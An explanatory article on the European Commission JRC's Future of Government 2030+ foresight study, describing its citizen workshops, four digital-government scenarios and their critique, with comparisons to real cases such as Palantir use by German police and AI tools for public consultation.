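# The Future of Government 2030+: the Joint Research Centre's four scenarios of digital government

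## How citizens' stories became four scenarios

The Future of Government 2030+ was a study of how digital technology might change the relations between citizens, governments and companies in Europe after 2030. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran it from October 2017 to November 2019, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Future of Government 2030+* (2023), a look back by the JRC team that did the work. It was a foresight study. Foresight teams explore several possible futures in a structured way, rather than trying to predict what will happen. They write scenarios, each a consistent description of one possible future, and ask what would follow from it and what people might want to do about it today.

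The project, FuturGov for short, produced four of them:

- DIY Democracy: the state has run short of money, and citizens organise public services for themselves.
- Private Algocracy: a few global data companies hold the power over citizens and governments ("algocracy" means rule by algorithm).
- Super Collaborative Government: officials and citizens make policy together, with the help of AI and real-time data.
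- Over-Regulatocracy: a strong and protective state ties its citizens up in rules and procedures.

Ordinary people in six countries spent half a day inventing characters and drawing their dealings with the government of the future. JRC staff then developed this material into four scenarios. Since the team called the project "citizen-centric", it matters how much of the citizens' material reached the finished scenarios and how much it was changed.

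### The request from DG CNECT

The idea came from DG CNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. In the first half of 2017, it asked the JRC's EU Policy Lab for a study of government in 2030 and beyond, according to the project's main report, *The Future of Government 2030+* (Vesnic-Alujevic, Stoermer and colleagues, 2019). A policy lab is a team in or near government that develops policy with the people it affects, using design methods.

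By then the Commission had spent almost two decades pushing public administrations online, starting with its eEurope initiative in 2000. In Malmö in 2009, ministers promised more accessible and interactive online services by 2015. Their declaration helped move the debate from e-government, which puts services online, to open government, which rests on transparency, accountability and participation. In Tallinn in 2017, ministers committed to designing services around the user. Most of this work aimed to modernise the existing administration.

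The FuturGov team deliberately set today's institutions aside. They thought specialists in public administration would carry the habits of existing government into their picture of the future, so they preferred citizens and students as participants. Four JRC researchers (Lucia Vesnic-Alujevic, Eckhard Stoermer, Jennifer-Ellen Rudkin and Fabiana Scapolo) wrote the report with the design scholar Lucy Kimbell.

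### The citizen workshops

The team looked for countries that differed in size, geography, voter turnout, trust in national government and the part citizens play in making policy. They settled on these six:

| Country | Turnout in national elections | Trust in national government | Citizen participation in policy making |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malta | 92% | 58% | strong |
| Sweden | 87% | 57% | strong |
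| Austria | 80% | 41% | weak |
| Ireland | 65% | 41% | medium |
| Poland | 51% | 33% | weak |
| Spain | 70% | 18% | weak |
| EU average | 66.5% | 37% | |

Trust ranges widely across the six countries, from 18% in Spain to 58% in Malta. Four of the six are above the EU average, so the selection leans slightly towards more trusting countries. It also leaves out the four most populous member states of the time (Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy).

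The team first tested its approach in Brussels with people from international civil society organisations, think tanks and universities. Local partners then ran the citizen workshops in their countries between November 2017 and March 2018. Most partners were policy labs or similar organisations, such as Medialab Prado in Madrid, GovLab Austria and a service design team at Cork County Council. Each partner recruited the participants, adapted the exercises to local conditions, led the session and wrote it up. JRC staff helped facilitate every workshop except one, where language was a barrier.

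Each session lasted half a day and had 15 to 40 participants. The partners looked for a mix of ages, genders, social backgrounds and degrees of political engagement. They also tried to include at least one person from government and one from business.

Participants first named current problems that mattered to them, including misinformation, migration, youth unemployment and public transport. They then drew a stakeholder map showing who has a part in the problem and who holds power over whom. To help participants think beyond the present, the facilitators showed excerpts from futuristic videos and reviewed major events from 15 years earlier to illustrate how much might happen in the next 15. They also presented "drivers of change", forces such as new technology that the JRC had identified in the academic literature.

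Each group then invented a persona, a fictional person living in 2030 or later, and drew a storyboard, a strip of pictures showing the persona dealing with government. The team used stories and drawings because government can be too abstract to discuss in general terms. When people tell a story about a character who needs a doctor or a permit, they have to decide who provides the service, who pays and who sees the data. The participants used the storyboards to redraw the stakeholder map for the future and identify what had driven the change. Finally, they presented priorities for a future government, including better education, institutional checks and balances and a reinvented public administration.

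Across all the workshops, 20 groups produced slightly more than 20 stories.

### From 20 stories to four scenarios

JRC staff first identified the assumptions about 2030 in each story and sorted them under seven headings: society; technology; the economy; policy, legislation and the role of the state; relationships between citizens and the state; new actors in those relationships; and the role of corporations. They then clustered similar assumptions to see which stories rested on related developments. Suppose parents run a school in one story and neighbours pay for a clinic together in another. Both stories assume a state that can no longer pay for services, so they would go in the same cluster.

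In the third step, the staff combined stories with strong similarities and plausible connections into a "raw scenario". They then filled it out with details and arguments from the original stories, and used desk research to fill gaps. This procedure is bottom-up, whereas many scenario teams start by picking two large uncertainties, cross them, and write one story for each of the four resulting combinations.

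The project's advisory board commented on the first version of the scenarios. Foresight and e-government experts from the EU Policy Lab and DG CNECT then reviewed them in a workshop and added material to make them more plausible. Foresight experts from two Commission departments and the European Parliament's research service discussed the final draft, and policy makers, researchers and civil society organisations took part in a validation session. Although the team had started from citizens to escape the mindset of government specialists, such specialists had a large say in what counted as plausible at the end.

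Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues judge scenarios by four criteria. A scenario must be plausible, meaning that it could conceivably happen, and consistent, meaning that its parts do not contradict one another. The scenarios in a set must be diverse, with different structures that lead in distinct directions. They must also be useful for decisions on the question at hand. Scenarios do not have to be probable, so one can still be good even if the events it describes never happen.

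All four scenarios also assume that democracy survives in one form or another, that no extreme disruptive event occurs, and that digital technology prevails. The first assumption is already strained in Private Algocracy, where The Future of Government 2030+ describes democratic participation as "almost an illusion". The second excludes wars, pandemics and financial collapses, during which governments have often changed fastest. The third suits a study for the Commission's digital department, but it leaves out any future in which people turn away from digital government or the systems fail.

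Given these limits, the claim that the four scenarios cover "the spectrum of plausible futures in a digitalized world" is too strong. About a year after the report appeared, the COVID-19 pandemic forced governments everywhere to change how they worked within weeks. None of the scenarios allows for such a shock. Each is better read as a gradual change taken far in one direction.

### Student concepts and a board game

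The scenarios were broad, so the team turned to design students to make them concrete. Between February and July 2018, more than 100 students and staff at six design schools, in Barcelona, London, Lucerne, Malmö, Milan and Poznań, used the scenarios as a brief. The last citizen workshops took place in March, so the earliest projects were probably based on drafts. Some schools spent a day on the task, while others ran a two-month course. They used speculative design, in which people make objects, films or imagined services to provoke discussion of a possible future.

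The exercise produced about 40 concepts. Mayor Bot, from Milan, is an AI adviser for a city government. It uses big data and open data to brief policy makers on the current situation and suggest alternative courses of action, and citizens use it to communicate with their administration. Its designers saw it as a remedy for poor information in politics. Garbage Privacy, from Poznań, is much darker. Citizens either hand all their data to digital companies and receive basic public services, or keep their privacy and lose education, health care and the chance to apply for a job. The students used household rubbish as their metaphor, asking what would happen if someone searched a person's bin for signs of health, political preference or social group.

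Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues were most interested in the concepts that started arguments within the team. They did not judge these two as proposals that a ministry could adopt, and neither is one.

The last product was a board game, also called FuturGov, whose rules Vesnic-Alujevic and Rosa describe in *Playable Policy Design*. Four to eight players each take a role in one of the four scenarios for 2030 and receive four draft policies. Over four rounds they accept, reject or try to amend the drafts, and an amendment needs the support of half the players. Players score points for influence and earn more when they collaborate, so they have to bargain. Coloured strings across the board show who has allied with whom. A session takes about two hours and ends with a discussion of the scenario and of the players' own hopes and fears.

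The team tested the game in more than 15 sessions of 4 to 40 people. Players reported that it was a good way to see an issue through someone else's eyes and that it started lively debates. This is weak evidence of learning, because the developers ran the sessions themselves and collected most of the feedback in a half-hour talk afterwards. Vesnic-Alujevic and Rosa do not claim that the game has raised "futures literacy", the ability to imagine and use different futures. They also observe that the winners often played an activist, a hacker or the "voice of nature", roles with little power today. But every role starts with the same resources, so the result probably reflects the rules of the game more than future politics. Vesnic-Alujevic and Rosa suggest trying versions with unequal starting positions.

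The project was presented to the public at the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's invitation, *The Future of Government 2030+* (2019), three members from different political groups were to host the final event on 6 March 2019, with an interactive session and an exhibition afterwards at the Commission's headquarters. The organisers meant it to open a debate ahead of the European elections that May.

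### How citizen-centric was it?

Published counts of the citizens who took part differ. The summary of the report by Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues gives more than 150 citizens, but this figure includes civil society organisations, think tanks, officials and business people. Their diagram of the project shows 150 participants in the six countries and another 25 in Brussels. Four years later, the EU Policy Lab reported approximately 130 citizens and around 25 others. These add up to about 155, which fits the summary, so the diagram most likely counts the Brussels group twice. If so, an average workshop had about 22 people, a few of them there for government or business.

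That is enough to generate stories but far too few to estimate what Europeans want, and the partners recruited for variety rather than drawing a representative sample. For comparison, the report's literature review mentions Iceland, where 950 randomly selected citizens took part in work on a new constitution. Participants also had only half a day to get through problems, maps, personas, storyboards and priorities, which left little time to test an idea against objections.

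The Future of Government 2030+ reports that technology came up as a strong driver in every workshop. This was to be expected, because participants had just watched futuristic videos and heard about drivers of change that the JRC had chosen. The finding is evidence of how people talk about the future after such an introduction. It is unclear how much they would have talked about technology without one.

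The largest gap is between the stories and the scenarios, because the report includes photographs and one sample storyboard but not the 20 stories themselves. Readers can request detailed workshop reports from the lab, but from the report alone they can't tell which parts of a scenario a citizen imagined and which came from the literature or a reviewer. For example, liquid democracy, in which voters can either vote directly or lend their vote to a delegate, appears in the report's literature review and again in the DIY Democracy scenario, but a participant in Madrid or Warsaw may also have thought of it.

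Some of the editing is visible in the Joint Research Centre's *The Future of Government 2030+*, a handout for students at the University of Zagreb who tested the project's materials in December 2018. It has an earlier wording of Private Algocracy, in which the EU's data protection law fails because big digital companies, mainly from the United States and China, refuse to obey it. In the 2019 report the law merely "did not bring the expected results", and the two countries are no longer in the list of drivers. The change may well be sensible, but it also changes who is to blame. The citizens' involvement had ended nine months before, and the report mentions no review round in which they were asked whether they recognised their stories.

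Kimbell and Vesnić-Alujević (2020), two members of the project, answer this sort of criticism in general terms in *After the toolkit*. They defend foresight and design as part of "anticipatory governance", a society's capacity to consider possible futures early and act on what it learns. They argue that evidence-based policy relies on valid and reliable findings about the past, while anticipation is meant to reframe a problem and let the people involved learn from each other as the situation develops. On this view, a workshop succeeds if it raises questions that officials would not have asked. Its participants need not be representative, because the workshop is not meant to measure opinion.

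In *Imagining democratic societies of the future*, Vesnic-Alujevic (2021) bases her argument on civic imagination, people's capacity to picture political arrangements different from their own. She treats the scenarios as tools for reflection that challenge preconceived ideas about government, and calls for broader perspectives and mixed methods in future work.

This defence is reasonable up to a point, and the 2020 essay acknowledges the risks. Kimbell and Vesnić-Alujević warn that people have unequal resources and competing agendas when they make and use futures, which raises the question of whose visions dominate. They urge caution about the claim that such methods can repair a democratic deficit, and they accept that the resulting knowledge is "not always reducible to 'evidence'". Yet the 2019 report uses it as evidence. It states that "the evidence from this project suggests" that dialogue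 between citizens and institutions should become a priority, and it reports a general feeling among participants that policy makers do not hear them. Both statements may be true, but a method that gives up the standards of measurement cannot establish what citizens in general feel, and recommendations based on such findings need other support.

The lab later based the new scenarios in *Futures of EU democracy* (Dujardin, Goran and colleagues, 2026) on material from more than 80 experts in three workshops. Citizen workshops ran as a separate strand of the same project. Staff again built the scenarios from the bottom up, by clustering what the workshops produced. The four scenarios are AI-facilitated direct democracy, a citizen pushback in which people form self-governing communities, an overreach by technocrats and a power grab by big technology companies.

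Two of these, the self-governing communities and the power grab, closely resemble DIY Democracy and Private Algocracy. One explanation is that the citizens of 2017 and 2018 saw much the same dangers as the experts did later, which would reflect well on the workshops. Another is that foresight staff tend to sort loose material into futures they already know. Publishing the 20 original stories next to the finished scenarios would help readers judge which explanation is right.

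## Two futures with a weak state: DIY Democracy and Private Algocracy

The state is short of money in both DIY Democracy and Private Algocracy. The two scenarios differ in social trust, which is strong among neighbours in DIY Democracy, while people in Private Algocracy live isolated lives.

### DIY Democracy

After the 2008 financial crisis, technology raises productivity without creating enough jobs, companies outsource more tasks to gig workers, and incomes across Europe fall. Income tax is the state's main source of revenue, so revenue falls too. Meanwhile, a small group of super-rich owners earns more from global deals and user data, and hides the money in tax havens. The state can no longer pay for good schools, transport or health care, so people begin to run services themselves, using the sharing platforms they already have.

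The weakest part of DIY Democracy is its assumption that governments would keep relying on income tax for years while incomes disappear. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues attribute this to "the specifics of the taxation system" and to lobbying by the super-rich. Yet in Over-Regulatocracy, governments facing similar automation respond by taxing data, AI and robots. The state's poverty in DIY Democracy therefore results from political failure and not from technology alone.

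Schooling shows how the new services work. Public schools still exist, but they teach only basic qualifications, which are not enough for a good job, so citizens run peer-to-peer courses online and in person. For example, a retired engineer might teach mathematics to 12 teenagers in her town. She could find them through a platform that runs on open-source software, and their parents could do repairs or childcare for her in return. Translation software would let a teenager in another country join. If the course goes well, a small firm may start selling tools to people who want to copy it.

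All this depends on the town having a retired engineer and parents with time to spare. A town where most adults juggle short contracts has fewer people free to teach and probably needs them more. Employers also can't easily tell what a certificate from such a course is worth. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues warn that education could become unequal, skills could differ from place to place, and poor health services could even lead to epidemics. The rich avoid these problems by buying luxury schooling and health care from companies. The society needs strong shared values to hold together, but its services tend to widen the gaps between people.

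Citizens have most of their political power in the municipality. In 2028, under pressure from social movements, many municipalities adopt liquid democracy, in which citizens vote directly or through a delegate they can replace at any time. A resident might vote directly on a new bus line but let a teacher she trusts vote for her on schools, then take her vote back when the teacher supports closing one. Some local governments and parties, such as the Pirate Party, already used small versions of this system in 2019. National and European politicians keep ordinary elections every four to six years because they want continuity.

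Delegates in this system listen closely to their supporters and often lose their positions. A delegate who may lose her votes next week has little reason to defend an unpopular project whose benefits are ten years away. Citizens control the municipality, but national and European governments still handle regulation and share out resources between regions. Large companies lobby those governments and pay for basic services, such as waste management and digital infrastructure, to gain influence. A neighbourhood that runs its school on free software could still depend on a company for its network.

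The 2019 report cites two existing projects as early signs of this future. After the financial crisis, Athens had little money for services, and residents began to improve their neighbourhoods themselves. Outdated regulations and a lack of support hindered many of them. The city then set up synAthina, a platform where people submit activities and ideas and contact officials, organisations and businesses that can help. In Vienna, volunteers at the Wiener Lerntafel give free lessons to children from disadvantaged families. About half the city's pupils have a first language other than German, and many of their parents cannot help with schoolwork.

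Both projects are good evidence that citizens will organise services when public ones fall short, but not that citizens could do without the state. A city government set up synAthina, and the Lerntafel supports children who still attend public schools.

### Private Algocracy

In Private Algocracy, the EU's data protection law and later rules on AI do not have the expected effect, so companies go on collecting data everywhere. Those with the most data build the best analytic tools and buy up promising start-ups. They create "walled gardens", sets of connected services that people can leave only by replacing all their digital tools at once. Eventually two blocs remain, one American and one Chinese, and Europe is mainly a market for both. European governments cannot afford to build digital infrastructure, so they privatise it and then hand public services, even military ones, to private operators.

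In Private Algocracy, managers, mainly from the digital companies, replace politicians, and decisions are fully automatic. Software infers what citizens want from their data, without asking them. Elections continue as what Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues call "Tinder politics", in which an app suggests how to vote and people follow it because they see no other choice. Services are efficient, and citizens receive a kind of minimum pay because the companies need customers with money to spend. But people have no privacy, and they may have to eat healthily and take supervised exercise to qualify for public health care. Most work on short contracts, and many are lonely.

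In Private Algocracy, the government can't pass a stricter law or cancel a contract, because companies hold both the data and the tools for making decisions. Suppose a health service wrongly refuses people treatment. To find the error, officials would need the patients' records, which a company stores, and would have to test software that the company owns. If they cancelled the contract, they would have no system to run the service. Voters can't force a change either, because the same companies own the media and citizens hardly ever hear of a scandal.

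The comparison table in the 2019 report lists this scenario as "The Private AI Surveillocracy", probably a name left over from a draft. Democracy was meant to survive in all four scenarios, but little of it remains in this one, where there might be no need for a state at all after 2050.

### The merger of 2023 and the scores of 2027

Each scenario includes an invented history that leads from the recent past to 2030, and some of its dates have now passed. A wrong date matters little compared with whether the scenario's mechanism works without the invented event.

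In the Private Algocracy scenario, Alphabet, Amazon, Yahoo, Facebook and eBay merge in 2023, followed a little later by the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Neither merger happened. The American list was odd even in 2019, because it leaves out Apple and Microsoft, which are among the five digital giants listed in the report's literature review.

But the mechanism doesn't require a merger. A ministry can depend heavily on one of several competing suppliers if changing to another would take years. In the German monthly *Blätter*, the investigative journalist Sonja Peteranderl describes the enormous market power of American technology companies and names Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the few that dominate AI. OpenAI is a young company that grew into this group, whereas in the scenario the giants take over all kinds of promising start-ups. Power is concentrated,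 but the largest companies compete with each other more than they do in the scenario.

In the same history, Europe adopts a version of China's social credit system in 2027 to reward good behaviour and detect early signs of terrorism and unrest. Three years later, everyone has a microchip with an electronic identity. So far the EU has done the opposite, banning social scoring in its AI Act. The history does not explain who would decide to adopt the system or how it would get past European courts.

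The 2019 report also gives a misleading picture of the Chinese original. It describes a system, introduced in 2014, in which "each individual is scored" on political, social and economic conduct, including time spent on video games. A few lines later, it describes participation as voluntary until 2020, when it will become compulsory. These statements can't both be right, because a voluntary scheme does not score everyone.

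China's social credit system consists mostly of official blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies, along with local pilot schemes, some of which give residents points. China did not introduce a compulsory national score in 2020. A blacklist can do serious harm, for example by stopping someone who has ignored a court judgment from buying a plane ticket, but it punishes particular conduct, and public authorities run it. As an early sign of the future, the example supports a fear of state surveillance much more than a fear of rule by private companies.

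### Palantir and the German police

Palantir, the report's other example, fits better. The American company makes software that combines separate databases and searches them for patterns. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues noted that police in the German state of Hesse had been testing its Gotham program since 2017 to track Salafists. Critics objected that the software connected data that the law keeps apart, and feared that it might give American intelligence services access to police databases.

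Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham. It passed a law permitting this kind of analysis in 2018, and Hamburg followed in 2019 (Bäuerle, 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). On 16 February 2023 Germany's constitutional court declared Hamburg's law void (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). It also found Hesse's provision incompatible with the constitution, but let the police keep using it under certain conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. According to GFF, a German civil-rights organisation that brought the complaints, Hesse got this extra time because its Palantir platform was already in operation. This is a modest example of the dependence in Private Algocracy, because the police's reliance on the software delayed the full effect of a successful constitutional complaint.

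The judges allowed automated analysis in principle but demanded proportionate rules, and Bäuerle describes the wave of new federal and state laws that followed. By September 2026, two of the new laws faced constitutional complaints. GFF argues that the rules in Hesse and Bavaria still fall short of the 2023 judgment. The eight people behind GFF's Bavarian complaint include a criminal defence lawyer and members of a football supporters' group. They have some reason to worry even if they are never suspects, because the Bavarian system also searches data on witnesses, according to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung.

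While the legal dispute continues, some states have begun looking for other suppliers. On 24 November 2026, North Rhine-Westphalia announced that Celonis, a Munich company, would replace Palantir when the current contract expires in October 2027. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) puts the cost of the Palantir contract at €39 million over its whole term. Celonis won a Europe-wide tender at a lower price, for a term of up to seven years, and its software is to run only on systems that the police operate themselves. Palantir criticised the award and warned of security risks (Schmalenberg, *Palantir greift NRW-Entscheidung für Celonis an*).

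The other three states are moving more slowly:

- **Hesse:** The licence is due to expire in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). The interior minister is ready to leave Palantir, as Rath (2026), in *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*, reports.
- **Bavaria:** The contract ends in April 2027, but the state can extend it by a year up to four times. The interior ministry wants more independence in the long run and says it cannot yet do without the software, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.
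- **Baden-Württemberg:** The state has a €25 million contract until 2030. It plans to have the software ready for use by the end of 2026 while it examines alternatives, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg*.

Baden-Württemberg is starting to use a system that it already hopes to replace. It also had little say over the terms. According to an official answer published by the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a Bavarian framework agreement had already fixed the duration, conditions and options for termination.

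Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why police forces get into this position. Police computer systems have grown complicated over many years, and forces are under pressure to analyse data faster, so a ready-made platform is attractive. The police then come to depend on the supplier, its technology and the structures that develop around it.

Some of that dependence concerns knowledge. heise online's *SPD and Greens against Palantir surveillance software* reports a warning from AG KRITIS, a group of critical infrastructure specialists, that Palantir's employees build and maintain the data pipelines, so they see how the system processes data and might gain access to the data itself. The legal scholar Jonas Botta argues in heise online's *Palantir under pressure* that the state must be able to examine such software even where trade secrets are involved,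 because otherwise it cannot check whether fundamental rights are being respected. Ministers must also answer to parliament for what the police do, and Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that they can't do so properly if they don't know how the software works.

A European supplier would solve only part of this. In *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue that proprietary software changes police work from within, whatever country it comes from. It removes bureaucratic friction, some of which is a safeguard. For instance, an officer who has to request a file from another authority must give a reason, and someone there can refuse. In Monroy's article, Tom Jennissen of the civil-rights group Digital Society objects to the Celonis contract on similar grounds. He says the main problem is automated data processing, and other companies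 will not necessarily do it better.

Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, sees power moving from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. This describes the German situation better than Private Algocracy does, because the police gain power over citizens while becoming dependent on a supplier. Kelber calls for open systems that independent bodies can inspect and that fall under European law alone.

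Germany is still a long way from the scenario. Public authorities control the police databases, judges have struck down a law, and one German state has changed supplier through an ordinary tender. The scenario allows for none of this. The German case supports the weaker claim that a state can end such a dependence, but that doing so takes years and is harder without a replacement ready.

### Foreign suppliers and foreign governments

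Elsewhere in Europe, police in Denmark and the Netherlands use Palantir, according to Monroy, while Switzerland and Belgium do not. France's domestic intelligence service has decided to switch from Palantir to the French company ChapsVision. Its German counterpart has reportedly also chosen a French system, according to DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026).

These decisions partly concern the US government. Peteranderl describes the heads of American technology companies as closer to that government than ever before, at a time when it has announced that it wants to influence European politics. Monroy reports the concern that American intelligence agencies could compel Palantir to disclose what its government clients are doing. A European contract may offer limited protection if the supplier also has to obey American law.

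In Private Algocracy, national borders lose their importance and companies outgrow every government. The scenario therefore offers little insight into the danger that a foreign government could use its hold over the companies. European officials worry about this danger in 2026 and have begun to choose suppliers partly by nationality.

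## Two futures with a strong state: Super Collaborative Government and Over-Regulatocracy

In the other two scenarios, governments have plenty of money and use AI throughout their work. Citizens in Super Collaborative Government get most services without asking for them and fully trust public institutions. In Over-Regulatocracy, citizens have generous rights on paper but struggle to claim them, and most have stopped voting. Both scenarios have much the same technology, so the difference must come from how governments use it.

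### Super Collaborative Government

In the Super Collaborative Government scenario, the economy grows steadily and pays for a strong welfare state. Citizens own their data and decide who may see it. Encryption and a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) control the sharing, and people who share more get small rewards, such as a free bus ride. AI systems track social problems in real time, simulate alternative policies and predict which services a person will need. Officials always combine this analysis with human judgement to guard against bias. Citizens help decide policy online, mainly in their municipality, and more than 80% of them vote in national elections.

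Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues mention only briefly that nobody fills in a tax form any more in this scenario. To illustrate, suppose a nurse has one salary, a savings account and a newborn daughter. Her employer reports the salary, her bank reports the interest and the hospital reports the birth. The tax office's software works out what she owes, deducts an allowance for the child and sends the result to the digital assistant on her phone. She only needs to act if a figure is wrong. The birth record also starts her child benefit without an application.

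Much of this needs no AI. The tax agency in Sweden, one of the six workshop countries, already sends people returns with most of the figures filled in, and many only have to approve them. It can do this because employers and banks must report what they pay. The nurse can't forbid her employer to report her salary, so she doesn't fully "own" that information. If employees had that right, tax evaders would use it. The method also works less well for people with irregular income from several sources, and this scenario has many young founders and flexible workers.

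Prediction is harder to reconcile with privacy. The council has a record of each birth, but it would have to guess who needs home care. To offer an elderly man help before he asks, its software would have to detect that he misses appointments or uses less electricity, and he may not want anyone to know. The council could ask his permission first, but if he refused, he would have to apply in the old way, so the council would have to keep the forms. Alternatively, software on his phone could make the prediction and keep the data there, though the council would still learn something about him once he accepted the offer. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues promise "full protection" of privacy without choosing between such arrangements. Their rewards for sharing data add to the problem, because a free bus ride matters more to someone who is short of money.

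The promise of human judgement is vague too. A city council can weigh an AI analysis of a new tram line, but officials can't review millions of tax bills and service offers one by one. Regulation in this future is "clear and simple, but irrevocable", which is strange in a society where citizens constantly take part in decisions.

In Tailored Taxes, a concept by four design students in Lucerne, citizens decide each year which policy areas receive 30% of their tax. The students wanted the tax return to become a pleasant occasion for thinking about public spending, and they accepted that some departments might disappear for lack of interest. That is a serious drawback, but the students had noticed a benefit of the tax form that the scenario leaves out. Although the form is a nuisance, it shows people what they pay and gives them a chance to object.

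### Mass participation

Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues caution that some people in this scenario may not want to take part, even under ideal conditions. They add that if very many people did, citizens would find it hard to follow the debate, even with AI to help them. The 2019 report cites an older JRC study for the view that it would be impossible to aggregate everyone's opinions.

Misuraca, Broster and colleagues (2010) made this warning in *Envisioning Digital Europe 2030* about a society that had split into many separate communities of interest. For a future much closer to Super Collaborative Government, they warned instead that extreme participation could paralyse government and that only the "time wealthy" would be able to take part.

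The distinction matters because software can now process large numbers of opinions fairly well. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries, in which the most common tools sort contributions, answer questions or translate. In France, an AI tool grouped the 1.9 million online submissions to the 2019 national consultation by theme. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. Its AI unit has built a tool called Consult to find the themes in such responses. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the review, but it struggled to identify missing themes, which is a serious weakness if an unusual objection turns out to be important.

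Software can also help citizens navigate online participation platforms. In a 2021 experiment on Madrid's platform, it grouped users by interest, suggested relevant proposals and summarised comments. Information overload fell, although the summaries needed more work.

Sorting opinions does not settle what to do about them. If 40,000 people ask for cheaper buses and 30,000 for lower local taxes, someone still has to choose, and to consider the people who never wrote in. The OECD states that AI cannot repair the weak link between participation and decisions. Most current uses are pilots or one-off projects, and local governments are the most active.

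Participatory budgeting has a stronger link to decisions, because residents decide directly how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Latin America in the late 1980s and reached European municipalities in 2001. By 2017, more than 3,000 European cities had tried it, and Portugal had introduced a national version. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues present it as an early sign of Super Collaborative Government. But the sums are a small share of public spending, which may be why governments are willing to give up control of them.

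Their other example is CitizenLab (now Go Vocal), a Brussels company whose participation platform more than 75 governments had used by 2019. The city of Cambridge used the platform in 2024 to consult residents on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, and council staff estimated that the AI tool halved the time they spent analysing comments. That is useful for ordinary consultation, but it is still far from the continuous joint decision-making in the scenario.

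### Over-Regulatocracy

In Over-Regulatocracy, European governments start with good intentions. Automation changes work, income gaps widen and false information spreads on social media, so they introduce a basic income, almost free basic services and strict rules for business. They then bring the leading digital platforms and the media under public ownership and employ the moderators themselves. AI drafts and updates the laws, and parliament passes 573 in a single year, or 11 a week. Most people live fairly well, but they suspect that the official news favours the government, and turnout falls below 15% in some countries.

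Registering to vote is one example of what has gone wrong. A citizen must first register with her municipality through a complicated digital tool. Her digital assistant is little help because the tool isn't compatible with other platforms. Once the municipality has approved her, she must upload her data to a national register through another tool, which runs only on an operating system she may not have. If she has just moved, the municipality might have her new address and the national register her old one, and strict privacy rules would stop officials from comparing the two. Each step has a legitimate purpose, such as preventing double votes or protecting her data, but she may still give up and not vote.

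Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues write that such rules ended up protecting the state more than its citizens. They point to automated rule-making and the fear of fraud, but do not explain the mechanism. A likely explanation is that wrongful payments are much easier to see than valid claims that people abandon. When an office pays benefits to someone who has no right to them, auditors can name the sum and the official responsible. But nobody records a mistake when someone with a valid claim gives up halfway through the form, and the office saves money. Officials therefore have good reason to add checks and little reason to remove them. Software that revises the rules using the office's own records would make this worse, because those records include detected fraud but not the people who gave up. Turnout is also so low that politicians lose few votes over the extra checks.

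A basic income for everyone is a poor choice for a story about welfare that people can't claim, because it needs hardly any application. A state that produces 11 laws a week but can't connect two registers is more plausible than it sounds, because connecting old databases takes money and agreement between the offices that run them, while another rule requires little from the people who make it.

The number of laws is a weak measure of bureaucracy because it depends heavily on what people count as a law. The 2019 report cites one count of 21,671 laws in force in Italy in 2007, compared with fewer than 10,000 in France and 5,000 in Germany. Other estimates for Italy exceed 150,000, about seven times as many.

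### The imagined events of 2022, 2024 and 2026

In the Super Collaborative Government scenario, the UN General Assembly votes in 2022 to introduce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, worldwide. No such vote took place, and the Assembly has no power to impose such a law on states. The scenario was roughly right that the GDPR would spread beyond the EU, but this happened in other ways. Brazil's data protection law borrows heavily from the GDPR, and foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU have to follow it.

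The same history includes a European Parliament of Mayors in 2026, where citizens join the debates in real time. The EU has not created one. The Committee of the Regions represents cities and regions, but EU lawmakers are free to ignore its opinions. The Committee has tried out AI for discussions at a workshop for young elected politicians, where, according to the OECD, a tool called DeliberAIde supported the facilitators.

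In the Over-Regulatocracy scenario, the European Parliament draws up a plan in 2024 to nationalise the digital platforms at EU level. In reality, two EU laws on large platforms took full effect that year: the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers market power. Both leave the companies privately owned. Nationalisation would have been very hard because the EU treaties leave the rules on property ownership to the member states. A European takeover might also have gained only the local offices of Google and Facebook, not the engineers and software in California.

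### Fewer forms and fewer rules

The "once-only principle" means that people give a piece of information to public administrations only once, and offices then share it with each other. In Over-Regulatocracy, the principle has failed because the systems are incompatible and officials interpret privacy law very strictly.

The real EU has made some progress. A 2018 regulation gave member states until December 2023 to be able to exchange official documents across borders for a list of common procedures. For example, a Polish student who applies to an Austrian university should be able to have the Austrian website fetch her diploma from Poland. Many national authorities had not connected to the system when the deadline passed, so the incompatible systems in the scenario were a realistic risk.

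The student has to ask for the transfer, and she can look at the document before the university receives it. This removes repeated paperwork without requiring the state to predict what she wants. It would solve much of the voter's problem in Over-Regulatocracy and avoid most of the conflict with privacy in Super Collaborative Government.

The history of Over-Regulatocracy also assumes that the EU will keep adding rules. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. Companies could report a cyberattack through a single entry point instead of informing several authorities, which is much the same idea as once-only. Digital-rights groups object that the package would weaken data protection. If they are right, the EU would move away from Over-Regulatocracy but also from part of Super Collaborative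 Government, which depends on the GDPR growing stronger until 2030. The package would also mainly cut costs for companies, whereas in Over-Regulatocracy much of the burden falls on citizens.

### The European Citizens' Initiative

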